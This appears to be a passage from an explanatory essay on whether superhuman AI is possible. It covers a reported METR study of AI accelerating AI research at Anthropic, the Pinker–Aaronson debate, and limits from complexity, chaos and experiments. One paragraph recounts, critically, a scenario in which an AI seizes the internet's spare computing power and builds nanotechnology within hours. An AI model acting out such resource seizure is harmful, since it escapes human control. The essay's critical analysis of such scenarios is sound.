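However, an explosion in research ability is not yet superhuman intelligence, so Chalmers adds the premise that large enough increases in *G* must bring increases in the other abilities we care about, which he calls *H*. The abilities might improve together, as they have tended to in language models. Or a system that is very good at AI research might build other systems that are good at *H*, just as an AI researcher who can't compose music could still train a model that does.

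The second way is more promising, but it needs more than research skill. A researcher training a system for a task needs relevant data or experience and a way to tell success from failure. AI research has plenty of both, but fields such as ethics lack a reliable test. Ord similarly argues that systems with unlimited computing power might still do poorly at tasks where no automatic test can rate the answers.

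The link between self-improvement and other abilities therefore has to hold in each domain separately, and it will probably hold sooner for engineering than for ethics. Chalmers thinks enough abilities will improve together to make any intelligence explosion interesting, but he regards the extent as an open question. If only some abilities improve, the result would be a system far beyond us at programming, mathematics and designing AI but ordinary elsewhere. Such a system could change the world drastically without meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

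### The speed of research at Anthropic

Until recently this was all theory. In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up AI research at a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that, on tasks with well-specified goals, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true rate was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

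The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Possible reasons for the lower estimate are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress and that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

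METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

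Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the researchers themselves must be working much more than twice as fast. Progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better methods. If the two had contributed equally, progress in methods would have to triple to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that counts these equally, making this research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas have also become harder to find in the meantime, so Cotra estimates that it takes perhaps ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally put the factor at about 12.

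This gap between labour and progress fits Thorstad's view that bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas absorb much of any speed-up, but it also shows that AI can largely overcome these obstacles, at least for a time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

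Ord gives a reason for caution about such extrapolations: measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth is heading for an asymptote, because that depends on what happens at levels nobody has reached. If monthly growth goes from 10% to 20% to 30% and the pattern continues, capability is still finite at every date, even though the early figures look like the start of an infinite explosion. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Two straight lines, the second steeper than the first, fitted those three better than a single curve that keeps bending upwards. This pattern fits a one-off speed-up, though the early part of a compounding one might look much the same.

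The factor of two also depends on the index's units. In Epoch AI's formula, the odds that a model passes a test grow exponentially with its score on the index, much as the odds of winning a game grow with a player's Elo rating. The acceleration would be smaller on a scale that compressed the upper part of the index and larger on one that stretched it. METR's study is therefore better evidence of how fast Anthropic's research is moving than of how much intelligence its models have gained.

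Companies and evaluators still have to decide when such a speed-up calls for action. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI has made progress about twice as fast as its best earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing dated 10 November, the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. These judgments did not require anyone to say how intelligent the models were, or imply that the models had improved as quickly at tasks without clear answers,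 on which METR had much less evidence.

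## Limits on a god-like mind

Chess programs beat every human player, but they still lose games to one another, so they can't all be playing perfectly. Superhuman intelligence requires only a similar lead over people on nearly all intellectual tasks. A god-like mind would have to know everything or be able to solve any problem. A proof that no such mind can exist would not rule out machines that outperform us.

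Critics and enthusiasts both conflate superhuman intelligence with god-like intelligence. In his 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium, Kelly denies that any AI will be "an instant god" and predicts that AI systems most likely won't be superhuman either. He had separated these claims in *Thinkism*, an essay he wrote for the blog around 2008. There he granted that people could probably build a machine smarter than themselves, perhaps well before 2045, and denied only that it would transform the world overnight.

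Kelly was responding to a scenario from enthusiasts in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power and works out how artificial proteins fold, all within hours. It orders some proteins by email, and two days later it has a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. The AI is supposed to be only smarter than people, yet it succeeds at every step on the first attempt. Ord notes that discussions of self-improvement sometimes make a similar leap, tacitly assuming that the process would end in omniscience or perfect rationality. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, warn that even AI far beyond human level might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate.

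### Pinker and Aaronson on a faster Einstein

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) is an exchange published on Aaronson's blog in June 2022. Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless, and complained that people describe it either circularly ("smarter than humans in every way") or as a mystical power to solve any problem. He proposed to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. For example, a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win would be stupid for one trying to lose, and it may work under professional rules but not under college rules. Since goals vary, and no physical system knows every law of its world "down to the last butterfly wing-flap", Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets",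 not an omnipotent superintelligence.

The butterfly example shows that no machine will be omniscient, but a machine could miss the butterfly and still know far more than we do. Pinker's definition of intelligence helps his opponents, because we can use it to ask whether a machine attains more of the goals people have, in more of the environments they care about. One of Aaronson's readers added that the same basketball player can work out a good strategy under either set of rules.

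Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence. As a test case, he offered an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. (Einstein needed about one year and eleven years for the two theories, and a thousandth of those is about nine hours and four days, respectively.) Aaronson then added equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, each able to work with thousands of copies of itself. He thought these minds would quickly become the main intellectual force on Earth, which was enough for him to call them superintelligent.

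The AI Einstein is faster than the real one but no more talented. Aaronson chose this to avoid assuming anything that might be impossible. If the brain works by computation, a simulation of Einstein is possible in principle, and so is a faster one.

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, Einstein held that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker saw little value in a machine that made such pronouncements in seconds. He also argued that speed helps little in a search through all possible scientific theories, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity. Progress depends on looking in the right places and on experiments that faster thinking can't shorten.

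The remark about politics doesn't weaken Aaronson's argument much, since he had asked for a team of different talents, not a mind that is right about everything. He answered the point about search by saying that Pinker had performed a "switcheroo". He said the simulation would already be as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts before anyone sped it up.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had taken part in the emails that led to the debate, raised a better objection. He imagined speeding up a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected relativity and atoms, and expected the result to be thousands of mediocre papers. He accepted that a sped-up Einstein would have produced relativity within days, but doubted anyone could say how much more he would have achieved. Aaronson had conceded that a thousand years of Einstein might add little to what Einstein actually did, though he considered this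 a radical view that needs an argument. Even if Davis is right, the example of a sped-up Einstein gives "superintelligence" a clear meaning, which was the point in dispute, but leaves open how large the benefits would be.

### Superpowers and square circles

The debate continued in July. According to Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the blogger Sarah Constantin had asked why Pinker, who defends the general factor (*g*) in human test scores, wouldn't extend it beyond the human range. Pinker answered that *g* describes differences among people and doesn't explain how minds work. He added that if a very high IQ score were enough for superintelligence, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

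He also explained that by "incoherent" he meant physically unrealisable. He accepted that people can define superintelligence and would recognise it if they saw it, but said the same of miracles and perpetual motion machines. He compared the word with "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, great strength, X-ray vision and so on, but no single physiology gives Superman all of these. We have machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, but they use different technologies.

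People use "incoherent" to make several different objections, and this one is about physical possibility. Aaronson pointed out that Pinker had therefore given up the claim that superhuman intelligence is a meaningless idea, since Aaronson calls something coherent if we could recognise it when we saw it. He then asked about a mind that surpasses von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a shortage of energy limited the size of the human brain, and evolution never selected it for skill at algebraic number theory. Aaronson saw no reason to think the human brain is anywhere near the physical limit.

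A perpetual motion machine would break the laws of physics, but Pinker didn't name a law that such a mind would break. The comparison with Superman is also weaker than it looks, because each intellectual task on the list is one that some people can already do, while nobody has ever had X-ray vision.

The remaining question is whether it makes sense to combine these abilities in one mind. Aaronson imagined a 19th-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books and doing difficult calculations, and asks what could be gained by bundling them. Each task was hard, as the sceptic thought, but the bundle did make sense, because a computer can do all of them. Language models that write programs and prove theorems look more like the computer than like Superman, although developers may still have to train each skill separately.

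Pinker's last reply was about cost. People in the 1960s predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which are possible but not worth building, and he thought duplicating every human ability might be similar. This is a reasonable doubt about what companies will do, but it no longer concerns what is possible.

### Questions that no program can settle

Some limits apply to every reasoner that works by computation. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no algorithm can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that has machine-checkable rules and is strong enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses both results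 under the heading "The Outer Limits of Reason".

Both results rule out a single method that settles every case, but neither shows that any particular case can't be settled by some method. We know that a program searching for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem will never stop, because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem. Likewise, a program searching for a flat map that needs five colours will never stop, because four have been proved to be enough. A machine could settle a million more cases than people ever will and still have infinitely many left, so undecidability doesn't limit how far it could get ahead of us.

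Gödel's theorem would give people an advantage over machines only if people were exempt from it. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that they are, because a mathematician can see that the statement a formal system cannot prove is true. But the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent, and people have sometimes trusted systems that turned out to contain contradictions.

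### Exponential search

Other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. Suppose a plan consists of a series of yes-or-no choices, and the only way to find the best plan is to check every possible plan. Each extra choice doubles the number of plans. A computer that can check about 1.1 trillion plans in the time available can handle 40 choices, since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion.

| Computing power | Plans checked | Choices covered |
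|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.1 trillion | 40 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,100 trillion | about 50 |
| 1 million times as much | 1.1 million trillion | about 60 |
| 1 billion times as much | 1.1 billion trillion | about 70 |

Every thousandfold gain in power lets a machine handle only about ten more two-way choices, because 2^10 is 1,024. On a task like this, a machine with vastly more power than we have would do only slightly better.

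A better method can help far more than a faster computer. If the program can discard bad plans early, so that each extra choice multiplies the work by 1.41 instead of 2, the original computer can handle 80 choices. Chess programs come close to this when they examine good moves first. Pinker was therefore right that the quality of a search matters more than its speed, but a machine might also have better methods.

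The writer Ramez Naam used complexity to argue against an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only 1.41 times as intelligent as they are, or about 70% of its own level. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the machine could copy itself and get a mind at 100% of its level. Naam's figures also assume a fixed amount of computing, but a capable machine could acquire more.

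Gwern breaks the general argument into steps and thinks each one is doubtful or false. According to the argument, most important problems are hard in the sense of complexity theory, so agents can solve only small versions of them. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger versions than the rest, get only a slightly larger reward, and make little difference in the long run.

One reason is that the theory usually concerns exact answers in the worst case. An example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every list. Yet people have found the shortest route for a problem with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest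 possible, which is close enough for a delivery company.

People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines painted on the floor. Two agents that face the same exponential curve may also start from very different points on it because their hardware runs at different speeds, which the theory leaves out.

Gwern's other reply is that small advantages can have large effects. A sprinter wins by a fraction of a second, and an investor who beats the market by 1% a year will eventually be very rich. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating that implied it would beat Magnus Carlsen at his peak in about 94% of games. Ignoring draws, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. But the effect depends on competition or repetition. If no rival is trying to undercut a delivery company, a route that is 1% shorter saves it only 1% of the fuel.

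Complexity matters most where an approximate answer is useless, as in codebreaking. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a nearly correct key does not decrypt the message. If no shortcut exists, even a machine with a billion times our computing power could not find the key in practice. But Gwern points out that spies seldom attack the mathematics, since they can steal the key, tamper with the computer or find a bug in the software. Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent".

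### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, pairs this with Gödel's theorem as a limit on any algorithmic agent that observes the world with finite precision. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast stays useful for about

*d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days,

where *e* is the error at the start and *E* is the largest error anyone can tolerate. With a doubling time of five days and a starting error one-eighth of what is tolerable, the forecast lasts 15 days. Making the starting error a thousand times smaller adds ten doublings, or 50 days. As with exponential search, a huge improvement in one quantity brings a modest gain in the other.

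The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large ones. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days. For decades meteorologists have put the limit at roughly two weeks.

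Vonich and Hakim challenge that figure. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts for 2020 matched what had happened. The error at ten days fell by an average of 86%, and the forecasts still had some skill after 30 days. But they used hindsight, and no one knows whether such starting conditions could be found in time for a real forecast. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, the error fell by at most 21%. Much of the gain therefore came from compensating for GraphCast's faults.

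*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites evidence that some earlier AI weather models don't reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors. A model with this defect would make the weather look more predictable than it is.

Whatever the exact limit, chaos restricts how far a machine can get ahead of people at this task. If human forecasters can predict 10 days ahead and the limit is 30, no mind will ever predict 100 days ahead. Not every task involving a chaotic system is limited in this way, because a mind that can't predict an unstable process may still be able to control it. Nobody can predict for long which way a stick balanced on end will fall, but a person can hold it up by continually moving their hand.

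### Hurricanes in 2026

Hurricane forecasting is an example of a bounded lead. Google DeepMind reports in *WeatherNext* (2026) that its model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that usually takes about a decade. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. According to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

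The model also predicts storms' paths better than the specialists at the US National Hurricane Center. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to early September, the model's predictions five days ahead beat the center's official ones by as much as 30%. The center had been using AI models since 2025, so its specialists also had help from AI.

Still, the model's three-day forecasts miss a storm's position by about 100 km on average. DeepMind now runs 1,000 scenarios for each storm because it can't predict which one will happen. The model predicts a storm's strength only about as well as the official forecasts do, and a tool that blends several models does better.

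Its forecasts can also swing back and forth every few hours. The center's forecasters prefer gradual changes, even if they make the forecasts somewhat less accurate, because officials have to decide whether to evacuate whole cities. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the center says that the specialist is "more important than ever". He explains that the algorithm doesn't use live data from aircraft and satellites to work out the storm's current structure. Engineers might close that gap, but the uncertainty that comes from chaos would remain.

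### Kelly on experiments

Kelly uses the word *thinkism* for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every paper and thinking hard, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on cells can't go faster than the cells grow, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and somebody has to test whether the omission matters.

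Protein folding, one of the feats in the scenario Kelly mocked, has since become a good test of his view. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins without new experiments on each one, which is more than he seemed to expect thinking to achieve. But it can do this only because it learned from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring.

Existing data may also contain more than people have noticed. Mateus Araújo, a reader of the debate between Pinker and Aaronson, argued that the theoretical basis for special relativity was in place by 1862. If so, a fast enough Einstein could have found the theory 43 years early without any new experiment.

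When new experiments are necessary, a clever researcher needs fewer of them. Suppose 1,000 explanations are equally likely and each experiment gives a yes-or-no answer. A researcher who tests the explanations one at a time will need about 500 experiments on average. One whose experiments each rule out half of the remaining explanations will need about ten. No intelligence can do better than about ten on average, because a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information. With a million explanations, the figures are about 500,000 and 20.

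Each discovery therefore takes at least as long as the experiments it requires, which rules out the god-like AI Kelly describes, one that makes discoveries instantly. How much faster than people an AI could be within this limit depends on how much time human research now wastes. Kelly himself accepts that AI will significantly accelerate discovery.

### Games that skill can't win

In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw. Most adults can learn to play perfectly, so no machine will be better at it than a careful person. In Connect Four, the first player can always win, so even a perfect player who moves second will lose to anyone who has memorised the winning strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, nobody can gain an edge over an opponent who chooses at random.

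These strictly limit how far a machine can surpass humans, but only at those games and only against an opponent who plays perfectly. People are bad at choosing at random, so a program that spots their habits can beat them at rock, paper, scissors. In chess, where people make mistakes in almost every game, machines have a large lead.

Some real conflicts resemble an unbalanced game. A brilliant general with 100 soldiers may lose to a mediocre one with 10,000, and a skilled negotiator can't get a good price from someone who doesn't need to sell. A superhuman machine that starts with little money and no allies could be in the same position, although it might be better than we are at acquiring both.

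### Where improvement would stop

Kelly asks what evidence we have that humans aren't the limit of intelligence. There is some, since machines have passed us at chess, Go and predicting the paths of hurricanes. Gwern notes that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as good at catching mice, and that humans have about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but together they were enough for humans to take over the planet.

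Ord lists six ceilings at which self-improvement might stop:

- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, could lose unbalanced games and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
- Energy and matter are limited. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
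- The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power compared with some other design.
- Training data leave out much of what people know, especially what they can't put into words.
- Flaws in the AI system that starts the process could stall it earlier.

Improvement would stop at the lowest ceiling that the system couldn't get past. Undecidability, chaos and unbalanced games belong to the highest ceiling, so a system might stop improving before they became its main obstacle. It might get past a ceiling on chips or network design if it could invent a replacement, but missing data could hold it near the human level in some fields while it went far beyond us in others. Ord suggests that two intelligence explosions might therefore end at different levels, depending on how each began.
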